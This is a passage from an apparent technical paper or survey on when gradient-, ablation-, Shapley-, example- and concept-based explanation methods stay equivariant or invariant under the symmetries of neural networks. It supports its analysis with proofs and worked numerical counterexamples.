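The gradient therefore transforms by the inverse transpose of $\rho$. If the representation is orthogonal, the inverse of $\rho$ is its transpose, so $(\rho^{-1})^{\mathsf T}=\rho$ and the gradient is equivariant.

The gradient of an invariant function can fail to be equivariant when $\rho$ is not orthogonal, which can happen when features have different units. Suppose a dataset records the width of a rectangle in feet and its height in yards (one yard is three feet). A quarter turn exchanges the two sides, so $\rho$ takes $(w,h)$ to $(3h,\,w/3)$. The perimeter in feet, $f(w,h)=2w+6h$, does not change, and its gradient is $(2,6)$ everywhere. Equivariance would require the gradient after the turn to be $\rho\,(2,6)=(18,\,2/3)$, but it is still $(2,6)$, which is what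 the inverse transpose of $\rho$ gives.

SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradient over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. If the noise has the same spread in every feature, orthogonal matrices do not change its distribution, so the expected result is still equivariant. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, and these are guaranteed to be equivariant only under reorderings of the features. For example, rotating the gradient (1, −1) by 45° gives (1.41, 0), and taking absolute values leaves this unchanged. Taking absolute values first gives (1, 1), which rotates to (0, 1.41), perpendicular to the other result.

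All of this assumes that $f$ has a gradient at $x$. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no gradient at $(1,1)$. Swapping the two entries leaves this input unchanged, so an equivariant explanation must give both entries the same score. However, software that assigns the whole gradient to the first of two tied entries returns $(1,0)$.

### Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient

Many methods multiply the gradient by the difference between input and baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar cover them with a single formula,

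$$e(x)=(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1\varphi(t)\,\nabla f\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt,$$

where the weight $\varphi$ determines how much each point on the line from the baseline to the input counts. A constant weight of 1 gives Integrated Gradients. Putting all the weight on the end point $t=1$ gives Input×Gradient, which normally uses the zero baseline. Putting it on finitely many points gives the sums that software uses to approximate the integral, so the guarantee holds for these approximations too.

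Suppose that the baseline is invariant, $\rho\bar x=\bar x$. Then

$$\rho x-\bar x=\rho(x-\bar x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar x+t(\rho x-\bar x)=\rho\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big),$$

so the path to the transformed input is the transformed path. For an orthogonal representation, the result for plain gradients applies at every point of the path, and $\rho$ comes out of the integral:

$$e(\rho x)=\rho(x-\bar x)\,\odot\,\rho\int_0^1\varphi(t)\,\nabla f\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

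The proof is complete if $\rho$ also satisfies $(\rho a)\odot(\rho b)=\rho(a\odot b)$ for all $a$ and $b$, where $\odot$ is the entrywise product. Permutation matrices have this property because reordering two lists in the same way and then multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result as multiplying first and then reordering.

Permutation matrices are the only invertible matrices $\rho$ that satisfy $\rho(a\odot b)=(\rho a)\odot(\rho b)$ for all $a$ and $b$. To see this, let $a$ and $b$ each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the 1s are in different places $j$ and $k$, then $a\odot b=0$, so $\rho_{ij}\rho_{ik}=0$ for every row $i$, and no row of $\rho$ has two nonzero entries. If both 1s are in place $j$, then $\rho_{ij}^2=\rho_{ij}$ for every row $i$, so every entry of $\rho$ is 0 or 1. An invertible matrix with both properties has exactly one 1 in each row and column, so it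 is a permutation matrix.

A guarantee that covers all invariant networks also needs the invariant baseline. Consider the simplest invariant network, which adds up its inputs. Its Integrated Gradients attribution is $x-\bar x$, so

$$e(\rho x)-\rho\,e(x)=\rho\bar x-\bar x,$$

which is zero only if the baseline is invariant.

Under cyclic shifts, the invariant baselines are the constant signals, which for colour pictures are pictures of a single colour. Quarter turns have more invariant baselines, such as a picture that darkens equally towards all four corners. The all-zero baseline is invariant under every representation, because every matrix maps zero to zero. Input×Gradient with this baseline therefore needs only a permutation representation.

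### Symmetries that mix coordinates

Networks that process the positions of atoms or points on a surface are often invariant under rotations. Rotation matrices are orthogonal but usually not permutation matrices.

Take a function of two points $p$ and $q$ in the plane that outputs their inner product $p_1q_1+p_2q_2$. Rotating both points together leaves the output unchanged. The gradient with respect to $p$ is $q$, so Input×Gradient gives the coordinates of $p$ the scores $(p_1q_1,\;p_2q_2)$. Now rotate by about 53°, using the matrix

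$$\rho=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | $p$ | $q$ (the gradient with respect to $p$) | Scores of $p$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| After the rotation | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.12, 1.12) | 1 |
| What equivariance requires | | | (0.6, 0.8) | |

The gradient rotates correctly with the points, but the entrywise product does not. The cosine similarity between the scores after the rotation and the scores that equivariance requires is 0.73. The zero baseline is invariant, so the failure is entirely due to the representation. Integrated Gradients halves all these scores and fails in the same way.

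The sum of a point's scores does not change, however. It is the inner product of position and gradient, and for any invertible $\rho$

$$(\rho a)^{\mathsf T}\,(\rho^{-1})^{\mathsf T}b=a^{\mathsf T}b.$$

If the symmetry acts separately on each point and the baseline is invariant, summing a point's coordinate scores gives an exactly invariant score for that point. For rotation-invariant networks, one can therefore report one score per point or show the gradient as an arrow at each point. The individual coordinate scores depend on the orientation of the axes.

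Changes of scale and sign are less of a problem. If $\rho$ reorders the entries and also multiplies each by a nonzero factor, the gradient picks up the reciprocal factors. These cancel in the product of input and gradient, so the scores are only reordered. For the rectangle, Input×Gradient gives (12, 6) before the quarter turn and (6, 12) after it, so each side keeps its contribution to the perimeter in feet. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a related property, affine scale invariance, as desirable. Under this property, the attribution of a temperature does not depend on whether the model gets it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

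This cancellation also means that $\rho'=\rho$ can be the wrong choice for the equivariance score. The function $x^2$ is invariant under changing the sign of $x$, and Input×Gradient gives the positive score $2x^2$ for both signs. With $\rho'=\rho$, the similarity would be −1, although the explanation is sensible. For such symmetries, $\rho'$ should include only the reordering part of $\rho$.

Rotating an image by 45° satisfies none of the conditions in this section, because the matrix that interpolates the pixels is generally not even orthogonal.

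### Transforming the baseline with the input

The proof for Integrated Gradients used the invariance of the baseline only to replace $\bar x$ with $\rho\bar x$. If the baseline transforms together with the input, any baseline will do. Writing $\mathrm{IG}(x;\bar x)$ for the attribution of $x$ with baseline $\bar x$, we get the joint identity

$$\mathrm{IG}(\rho x;\,\rho\bar x)=\rho\,\mathrm{IG}(x;\,\bar x)$$

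for every permutation representation. Replacing $\bar x$ with $\rho^{-1}\bar x$ shows what happens if the baseline stays fixed:

$$\mathrm{IG}(\rho x;\,\bar x)=\rho\,\mathrm{IG}(x;\,\rho^{-1}\bar x).$$

Explaining a shifted heartbeat with a fixed baseline therefore gives the same result as explaining the original heartbeat with the baseline shifted the opposite way, then shifting the attribution. So if a network is exactly invariant, Integrated Gradients can fail to be equivariant only because it is sensitive to the choice of baseline. In the earlier toy example, the attribution at (1, 2, 0) with the baseline (0, 0, 1) is (1.5, 2, −1.5). Shifting it by one place gives (−1.5, 1.5, 2), which is the attribution found for (0, 1, 2) with the baseline (1, 0, 0).

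The identity also permits baselines that depend on the input, such as blurred copies of it, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* mentions as a common choice. If blurring a shifted picture gives the same result as shifting the blurred picture, Integrated Gradients with this baseline is equivariant, even though the baseline is not invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar are therefore stricter than necessary when they advise that only methods with an invariant baseline can guarantee equivariance.

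The symmetry-preservation axiom, that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores, is a special case of the joint identity. Swapping the features leaves both $x$ and $\bar x$ unchanged, so the identity becomes $\mathrm{IG}(x;\bar x)=\rho\,\mathrm{IG}(x;\bar x)$, which makes their scores equal. Lerma and Lucas (2021) prove the axiom directly for Integrated Gradients in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*.

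### Random baselines

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn at random, usually from the training data. Gradient SHAP estimates the same average from random baselines and random points along the paths. Taking the expectation of the last identity over the baselines gives

$$\mathbb E_{\bar x}\,\mathrm{IG}(\rho x;\,\bar x)=\rho\;\mathbb E_{\bar x}\,\mathrm{IG}(x;\,\rho^{-1}\bar x).$$

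The right-hand side equals $\rho$ times the expected attribution of $x$ if $\rho^{-1}\bar x$ has the same distribution as $\bar x$. Expected Gradients is therefore equivariant if the distribution of baselines is invariant, even if no single baseline is.

Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that the equivariance of Integrated Gradients implies that of Expected Gradients, without stating a condition on the distribution. The implication is correct if every baseline is invariant, because an average of equivariant explanations is equivariant. Training examples are rarely invariant, though, and then the distribution matters. For the toy network $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$, the expected attributions are:

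| Baselines, all equally likely | At (1, 2, 0) | At (0, 1, 2) | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1, 1.5) | yes |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (0.75, 1.25, 0) | (−0.75, 0.75, 2) | no |

These are exact expectations, so drawing more samples would not repair the second row.

Whether training data satisfy the condition depends on how people collected them. Points sampled from a surface in random order have a distribution that is invariant under reordering. Photographs usually have the sky at the top, so their distribution is not invariant under quarter turns. If all heartbeat recordings start at the same moment of the beat, their distribution is not invariant under shifts. Applying a random symmetry to every baseline can restore the condition.

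Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the low scores of Gradient SHAP to baselines that are not invariant, but they also report using the zero signal wherever a method needed a baseline. If zero was also the only baseline for Gradient SHAP, the method's expected output is ordinary Integrated Gradients, and the low scores on exactly invariant networks come from sampling noise alone.

### Other integration paths

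Straight lines from baseline to input can pass through regions where the gradients are noisy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that introduces the large structures of a picture before its fine details. They treat the difference between picture and baseline as a matrix $\Delta$ and split it by singular value decomposition:

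$$\Delta=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0.$$

Each term is a simple pattern whose singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. With the default setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, and a pattern half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%.

They prove that if a network is invariant under a quarter turn or reflection $T$, the attribution $\mathcal A$ satisfies

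$$\mathcal A(T\bar x,\,Tx)=T\,\mathcal A(\bar x,\,x).$$

This is a joint identity, so equivariance for a fixed baseline still requires $T\bar x=\bar x$, which the black baseline in their experiments satisfies. The rest of the proof resembles the one for Integrated Gradients. The transformation leaves the singular values unchanged, so the patterns fade in on the same schedule and the path transforms with the picture. The written proof covers only multiplication of $\Delta$ by a matrix on the left, which reorders rows, but it extends easily. A quarter turn transposes the matrix and reverses its rows or columns, which also preserves the singular values, as do whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

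The guarantee does not cover arbitrary reorderings of the pixels, so it is narrower than that of Integrated Gradients. For example, the sum of the products of all pairs of pixels in a 2×2 picture is invariant under every reordering. If the picture has a 2 and a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the 2 and the 1 belong to separate patterns, and Spectral Integrated Gradients with the default setting and the zero baseline gives them scores of 0.06 and 1.94, respectively. If both are in the top row, they belong to the same pattern, and each gets a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 1 in both cases.

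Some methods use the gradients to choose the path. For example, Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features with the smallest gradients first. Such a path can still be permutation-equivariant if the network is invariant, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes otherwise. Reordering the input reorders the gradients, so a rule that treats all features alike selects the same features in their new positions at every step. Equivariance can fail if the rule breaks ties by position, and Kim and colleagues are right that adaptive paths are not guaranteed to be equivariant. Other methods route the path through a separately trained generative model, which may lack the symmetry of the network being explained.

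### Replacing features

Ablation needs no gradients, so its guarantee also covers networks that are not differentiable. A permutation representation moves the entry at some place $\pi(i)$ to place $i$, so $(\rho x)_i=x_{\pi(i)}$. As before, $r_i(x)$ is the input $x$ with feature $i$ set to its baseline value. Replacing feature $i$ after the reordering has the same effect as replacing feature $\pi(i)$ before it,

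$$r_i(\rho x)=\rho\,r_{\pi(i)}(x),$$

provided that the two features have the same baseline value, $\bar x_i=\bar x_{\pi(i)}$. An invariant baseline ensures this. Since $f$ is invariant,

$$e_i(\rho x)=f(\rho x)-f\big(\rho\,r_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)=f(x)-f\big(r_{\pi(i)}(x)\big)=e_{\pi(i)}(x),$$

so the scores move with the features.

With the baseline (1, 0, 0), ablation of the toy network gives (0, 2, 0) at (1, 2, 0), but it gives (−3, 2, 2) at (0, 1, 2), where equivariance requires (0, 0, 2). The first entry is −3 because ablation replaces the 0 in (0, 1, 2) with the baseline value 1, which raises the output from 2 to 5. As with Integrated Gradients, transforming the baseline together with the input restores equivariance.

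Ablation also fails under rotations that mix coordinates. In the example with two points, setting one coordinate of $p$ to zero lowers the output by that coordinate's Input×Gradient score, so the scores again change from (1, 0) to (−0.12, 1.12). Setting both coordinates of $p$ to zero lowers the output by 1 before and after the rotation.

Feature Permutation replaces a feature's value with the value of the same feature in another input, and has little to do with permutation representations. The Captum version shuffles values among the inputs of a batch. This is ablation with a random baseline, so the condition on the distribution of baselines also applies here. However, if one transforms the whole batch with the same symmetry before explaining it, the baselines are transformed too, and the method is equivariant in expectation for any batch.

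Occlusion replaces one window of neighbouring features at a time, moving the window by a fixed step called the stride. Each feature gets the average score of the windows that contain it. The window positions form a grid that does not move with the input. One example has four features, windows of two, a stride of two, and the shift-invariant function $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4+x_4x_1$ with the zero baseline.

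| Input | Occlusion scores | Required scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 2, 0), shifted by one | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0, 2, 2, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1, 2), shifted by two | (0, 0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |

A shift by one place puts the two important features into different windows, but equivariance still holds for a shift by two, which maps windows onto windows. In general, occlusion with an invariant baseline is equivariant for exactly those symmetries that map the set of windows onto itself, apart from coincidences. For cyclic shifts, a stride of one is not enough, because a window must also wrap around from the last feature to the first. With a stride of one and no wrapping, the scores for (1, 2, 0, 0) are (2, 2, 1, 0), but shifting the input by one changes them to (2, 2, 2, 2).

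LIME has a similar problem with images. It varies a picture by switching off random subsets of its segments, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. The scores move with the picture only if the segments, and whatever replaces the ones switched off, move with it too. Algorithms that grow segments from a fixed grid of starting points can divide a picture differently after a small shift. LIME's random choice of subsets adds noise but no asymmetry, as long as it treats all segments alike. XRAI also depends on the segmentation because it adds up Integrated Gradients scores over segments, so its region scores can fail to be equivariant even when the pixel scores are.

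### Shapley values and DeepLIFT

The guarantees of Crabbé and van der Schaar do not mention Shapley values, but ablation's proof carries over almost unchanged. Let $v_x(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all others take their baseline values. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$e_i(x)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\Big],$$

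which is the average effect of adding feature $i$ when the features arrive in random order. With an invariant baseline, $v_{\rho x}(S)=v_x(\pi(S))$, where $\pi(S)$ contains the places $\pi(i)$ for $i$ in $S$. The weights depend only on the size of the set, so $e_i(\rho x)=e_{\pi(i)}(x)$.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) formulates a more general axiom, functional anonymity, for methods that remove features. Relabelling the features in both the function and the input should only relabel the scores. For an invariant network, relabelling leaves the function unchanged, so the axiom reduces to equivariance of the scores.

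Other versions of Shapley values replace the fixed baseline with a distribution. If the missing features take their values from random reference inputs, the distribution of those inputs must be invariant. If the missing values are drawn from the data distribution conditioned on the features in $S$, the data distribution must be invariant. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by regression on random sets of features. Its usual sampling depends only on the size of each set, so it adds noise but no asymmetry.

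DeepLIFT needs a stronger condition. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline, then passes scores backwards through the layers. Under its Rescale rule, each nonlinear unit multiplies the scores by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a result that this rule agrees with Integrated Gradients as the difference between input and baseline approaches zero, for networks made only of linear layers and monotone nonlinearities. Real inputs are further from the baseline than this result covers, so the guarantee for Integrated Gradients does not transfer to DeepLIFT.

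In fact, an invariant network and an invariant baseline are not sufficient. Consider two formulas for the same function, where $(z)_+$ stands for $\max(0,z)$:

$$h(a,b)=\big((a-1)_+-(b)_+\big)_+=\big((a)_+-1-(b)_+\big)_+.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar pair to show that DeepLIFT can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=h(x_1,x_2)+h(x_2,x_1)$, and suppose the network computes $h(x_1,x_2)$ with the first formula and $h(x_2,x_1)$ with the second. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ does not change the output, which is 1 at both (3, 1) and (1, 3).

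With the zero baseline, only the first term contributes at (3, 1). The unit $(x_1-1)_+$ rises from 0 to 2 as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 3, and DeepLIFT gives the scores (2, −1). Only the second term contributes at (1, 3). The input of its outer unit rises from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the unit halves the scores, and DeepLIFT gives (−0.5, 1.5) instead of (−1, 2). Integrated Gradients depends only on the function and gives (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), so swapping the inputs swaps the scores, as equivariance requires.

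The problem disappears if every layer is equivariant under reordering, as in the heartbeat network up to its pooling step. Reordering the input then reorders the activations in each of these layers, while the activations for an invariant baseline stay the same. The multipliers and final scores are therefore reordered in the same way as the features. *HiLRP* (2026) also passes scores backwards layer by layer, using relevance propagation in vision transformers, and has a theorem with the same premise.

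### Conditions and guarantees

All the guarantees in this table assume an exactly invariant network. "In expectation" means that the average over many runs is equivariant, while single runs contain noise.

| Method | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Orthogonal representation | Equivariant |
| SmoothGrad without absolute values | Orthogonal representation, equal noise in all features | Equivariant in expectation |
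| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Permutation representation; baseline invariant or transformed with the input | Equivariant |
| The same, summed over each point's coordinates | Symmetry acts on each point separately; baseline invariant or transformed with the input | One invariant score per point |
| Expected Gradients, Gradient SHAP | Permutation representation, invariant distribution of baselines | Equivariant in expectation |
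| Spectral Integrated Gradients | Quarter turns, reflections, reorderings of whole rows or columns; baseline invariant or transformed with the input | Equivariant |
| Ablation, exact Shapley values with one baseline | Permutation representation; baseline invariant or transformed with the input | Equivariant |
| Feature Permutation | Permutation representation; invariant distribution of batches, or whole batch transformed together | Equivariant in expectation |
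| Occlusion | Permutation representation that maps windows onto windows, invariant baseline | Equivariant |
| LIME on images | Permutation representation; segments and their replacements move with the picture | Equivariant in expectation |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | Permutation representation, invariant baseline, equivariant layers up to the pooling step | Equivariant |

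## Guarantees for example-based and concept-based explanations

Example-based explanations computed from the loss are invariant if the network's architecture is invariant. Example-based and concept-based explanations computed from internal activations are invariant if the activations come from an invariant layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar give short proofs of both results, without assuming an invariant baseline or a permutation representation.

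### Methods that use the loss

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the network and $L$ for the loss. Influence functions give the training example $x^n$ with label $y^n$ the score

$$e_n(x,y)=\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x^n),y^n\big)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means that more weight on the example during training would lower the loss on the input.

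TracIn does without $H$ and follows the training run instead. It takes the weights $\theta_t$ saved at several points during training, along with the learning rates $\eta_t$, and adds up

$$e_n(x,y)=\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(x^n),y^n\big)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),y\big).$$

Both methods use the input only through the function $\ell_x(\theta)=L(f_\theta(x),y)$, which gives the loss on $x$ for every possible setting of the weights. If $f_\theta$ is invariant for every $\theta$, then

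$$\ell_{\rho x}(\theta)=L\big(f_\theta(\rho x),y\big)=L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)=\ell_x(\theta).$$

The original and transformed inputs therefore have the same loss function and the same derivatives, so transforming the input doesn't change any training example's score. The same argument applies when a training example is transformed, so a training heartbeat and a shifted copy of it always get equal scores.

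The invariance has to hold for every $\theta$ because the methods differentiate with respect to the weights. For example, the network $f_\theta(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ with trained weights $\theta=(1,1)$ is invariant under swapping the two entries of $x$, but most networks with nearby weights are not. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $(f_\theta(x)-y)\,x$. For an input (2, 0) with label 1, TracIn with a single checkpoint and a learning rate of 1 gives the training example (1, 0) with label 0 a score of 2. Swapping the entries of the input leaves the output at 2 but lowers the score to 0. If the two entries share a weight, so that $f_\theta(x)=\theta\,(x_1+x_2)$, the score is 2 in both cases.

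Convolutional networks, graph networks and Deep Sets share weights in this way, so they are invariant whatever values the weights take. A network that learned invariance only from transformed training data is like the version with two weights, even if its outputs are perfectly invariant.

To save computation, Crabbé and van der Schaar differentiate only with respect to the last layer, and score only 100 training examples. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the product of two such gradients is

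$$\big[(p-y)^{\mathsf T}(p^n-y^n)\big]\,\big[h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n)\big],$$

leaving out the bias terms. Here $p$ and $p^n$ are the predicted probabilities, the labels $y$ and $y^n$ are vectors with a single 1, and $h$ denotes the activations that enter the last layer. The shortcut thus measures how similar the activations are and how similar the errors are. It remains invariant because the last layer comes after the pooling step.

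### Methods that read internal activations

Other methods compare activations directly. Representation similarity, where "representation" has its machine-learning meaning, scores each training example by the inner product $h(x)^{\mathsf T}h(x^n)$. The explanation from SimplEx consists of the best-fitting mixture weights:

$$e(x)=\arg\min_{w}\Big\lVert h(x)-\sum_nw_n\,h(x^n)\Big\rVert,\qquad w_n\ge0,\quad\sum_nw_n=1.$$

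Concept activation vectors apply a linear classifier to the activations, and concept activation regions a kernel-based one, whose boundaries can be curved.

All four methods have the form $e(x)=F[h(x)]$. If the layer is invariant, $h(\rho x)=h(x)$, then

$$e(\rho x)=F[h(\rho x)]=F[h(x)]=e(x),$$

whatever $F$ does with the activations. The proof does require $F$ to return the same result each time it receives the same activations. SimplEx can violate this, because several mixtures may fit equally well. If two training examples have identical activations, for instance, any division of weight between them gives the same fit. A solver with a random starting point can then return different weights for the same input.

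The guarantee fails on an equivariant layer. The toy network $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1$ has an equivariant layer that computes the three products, followed by an invariant layer that adds them. The concept "two neighbouring entries are both nonzero" is present in the examples (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), whose products are both (2, 0, 0), and absent from the examples (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose products are all zero. The linear classifier halfway between these two pairs of examples detects the concept if the first product exceeds 1.

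| Input | Products (equivariant layer) | First product above 1? | Sum (invariant layer) | Sum above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | yes | 2 | yes |
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | no | 2 | yes |
| (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | no | 2 | yes |

The classifier has learned where the concept occurred in its examples. Its invariance score at (1, 2, 0) is 1/3, although the network's output is the same for all three inputs. A Gaussian kernel would not help with these examples, because (0, 2, 0) is closer to (0, 0, 0) than to (2, 0, 0).

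Example-based explanations fail in the same way. If the training set contains (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), representation similarity on the products gives them the scores (4, 0) for the input (1, 2, 0), but (0, 4) after the input shifts by one place. Both examples score 4 for every shift of the input if similarity is computed on the sum of the products instead.

### Choosing a layer

One can usually identify the invariant layers of an exactly invariant network from its architecture. Layers before the pooling step are equivariant, and layers after it are invariant, because any function of invariant activations is also invariant. For the heartbeat data, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the third convolutional layer, which has 128 channels at each of 187 time steps, as the equivariant layer. Their invariant layer is the first dense layer after pooling, which has 32 activations.

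The description of the steerable image classifiers is less clear. The layer marked as invariant comes before global pooling, so its activations still have positions, and rotating the image by a quarter turn would move them. Unless the code pools these activations first, the results for the "invariant" layer are for an equivariant one.

An invariant layer is sufficient but not necessary. A linear classifier computes $v^{\mathsf T}h$ for some weights $v$, and on an equivariant layer

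$$v^{\mathsf T}h(\rho x)=v^{\mathsf T}\rho'h(x)=\big(\rho'^{\mathsf T}v\big)^{\mathsf T}h(x).$$

The result is invariant if $\rho'^{\mathsf T}v=v$ for every symmetry. Under cyclic shifts, this means equal weights at all positions within a channel, such as (1, 1, 1) in the toy example. But a classifier with these weights depends only on the sum of each channel, so pooled activations would work just as well.

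Kernel classifiers can benefit more from an equivariant layer because they can use the arrangement of the activations. Suppose the training set includes every transformed copy of each example, so that applying a symmetry to all the training activations returns the same set. The classifier is then exactly invariant if the fit has a unique solution and the kernel does not change when both its arguments transform together, as with a Gaussian kernel and an orthogonal $\rho'$.

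A classifier's perfect invariance score does not prove that the layer is invariant. The classifier may give the same answer for every input, or the activations may change without crossing its threshold.

Invariant layers also limit which concepts a classifier can detect. If a layer's activations are the same for a picture and its mirror image, no classifier can use them to detect "wheel on the left". Detecting concepts that depend on position or orientation requires an equivariant layer.

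### Comparing equivariant activations

Researchers often compare activations by distance, for example to find similar training examples or to draw a map of the data. On an equivariant layer, this distance depends on both how much the inputs differ in content and how much they differ by a symmetry. In the toy network, the activations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) are 2.83 apart although they come from shifted copies of one signal.

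Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, show that ignoring the equivariance of a network's activations can lower performance in later analyses, and recommend mapping the activations to invariant quantities first. They test this on a network that generates molecular graphs, where they can design an invariant mapping that loses no information, and on a rotation-equivariant image network, where random invariant mappings retain much of it. In both cases, the invariant activations worked better than the equivariant ones. They also observe similar problems in ordinary networks trained on transformed data.

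How much information a mapping loses depends on the group. If the symmetries are all the reorderings of a list of numbers, sorting the list loses nothing except the order. Under cyclic shifts, sorting loses too much, because (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) are not shifted copies of each other but have the same sorted list. Summing loses even more, since it gives 2 for both (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

Another option is to keep the activations and change the comparison. For an orthogonal $\rho'$, one can score each training example by its best match over all symmetries:

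$$e_n(x)=\max_{g}\;h(x)^{\mathsf T}\rho'[g]\,h(x^n).$$

Transforming $x$ only reorders the values over which we take the maximum, so the scores are invariant. In the toy example, they are (4, 4) for every shift of the input. Unlike the sum, this comparison still distinguishes (2, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 0), because the best match of (2, 0, 0) is 4 with itself and 2 with (1, 1, 0). The drawback is the search over the group, which is easy for 187 shifts but hard for the reorderings of a large graph.

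One can also design the network to avoid needing such a step. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, split the activations into an invariant part, which identifies the kind of object, and an element of the symmetry group, which gives its pose. They prove that the two parts together lose no information.

Without such a design, an invariant or equivariant output is little evidence that the internal layers are invariant or equivariant too. VoxMol, which generates molecules on a three-dimensional grid, learns to reconstruct rotated molecules correctly. But *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) finds that its activations for a molecule differ considerably between rotations, and that training on rotated copies reduces this difference without removing it. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational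 Equivariance* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between rotations of the same molecule, compared with 0.58 between different molecules. An example-based explanation that uses these activations would therefore be unreliable at matching a molecule with its rotated copy. The same paper describes the opposite case, EScAIP, a molecular model whose internal layers are all exactly invariant under rotation but whose final output step is not. Concept classifiers on those layers are therefore also invariant.

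### Measuring how a layer responds

If a network has no exact symmetry, its architecture does not show which layers are close to invariant or equivariant. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fitted a transformation to the activations and found that most layers of deep networks change in a simple, predictable way when the image changes. The scores in *SEIS* test for such a relationship without fitting a separate transformation for each symmetry.

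The inputs are a batch of images, transformed copies of them, and one layer's activations for both. The procedure arranges each set of activations as a matrix with one row per position in the image and one column per combination of image and channel. Singular value decomposition then reduces each matrix to the main patterns across positions, keeping 99% of the variance. Finally, canonical correlation analysis looks for pairs of directions, $w_i$ for the original images and $v_i$ for the transformed ones, along which the two sets of activations have the highest correlation $\kappa_i$. With $r$ pairs, the scores are

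$$S_{\text{equiv}}=\frac1r\sum_i\kappa_i,\qquad S_{\text{inv}}=\frac1r\sum_i\kappa_i\,\big|\cos(w_i,v_i)\big|.$$

High correlations mean that a matrix can recover most of the original information from the transformed activations. The invariance score also requires the directions to agree. In a check on handwritten digits, both scores were close to 1 for unchanged activations and close to 0 for random ones. Under shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score fell sharply.

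As written, however, the formula for the invariance score can give 1 even when every activation has moved. The vectors $w_i$ and $v_i$ contain coefficients with respect to two separately computed sets of patterns. If a transformation only rearranges positions, as a quarter turn does, the second set consists of the rearranged patterns of the first, so the coefficients can agree perfectly. In the check on digits, interpolation and lost borders may have prevented this. Converting both directions back to image positions before comparing them would solve the problem.

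In ResNet-18, trained on small photographs, the equivariance score is about 0.95 in the early layers and declines with depth, while the invariance score rises from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settle within the first ten rounds of training. Training on transformed images raises both in the deepest layer, from about 0.45 to 0.62 for equivariance and from 0.28 to 0.41 for invariance. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, has invariance scores of only 0.03 to 0.06 throughout. All these scores are for small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Even the highest invariance score, 0.41, is far from 1, so the guarantee for invariant layers applies to none of these layers.

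The scores compare positions, so they are not suitable for layers after global pooling, where only one position remains. For those layers, one can compare $h(\rho x)$ with $h(x)$ directly, using the similarity between unrelated inputs as a reference value, as in the molecular results.

### Learned features

Concept classifiers can find only the concepts that someone has collected examples for. Sparse autoencoders instead learn features from the activations themselves, and people try to interpret the features afterwards. They approximate the activations as a sum of a few vectors $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

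$$h(x)\approx\sum_iz_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where most of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are zero. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder adds up the vectors.

On an invariant layer, the strengths are invariant for the same reason as any other function of the activations. On other layers, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation of an object. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this duplication by assuming that each symmetry acts on the activations approximately as a matrix $M_g$. The strengths can then stay the same while the dictionary vectors transform:

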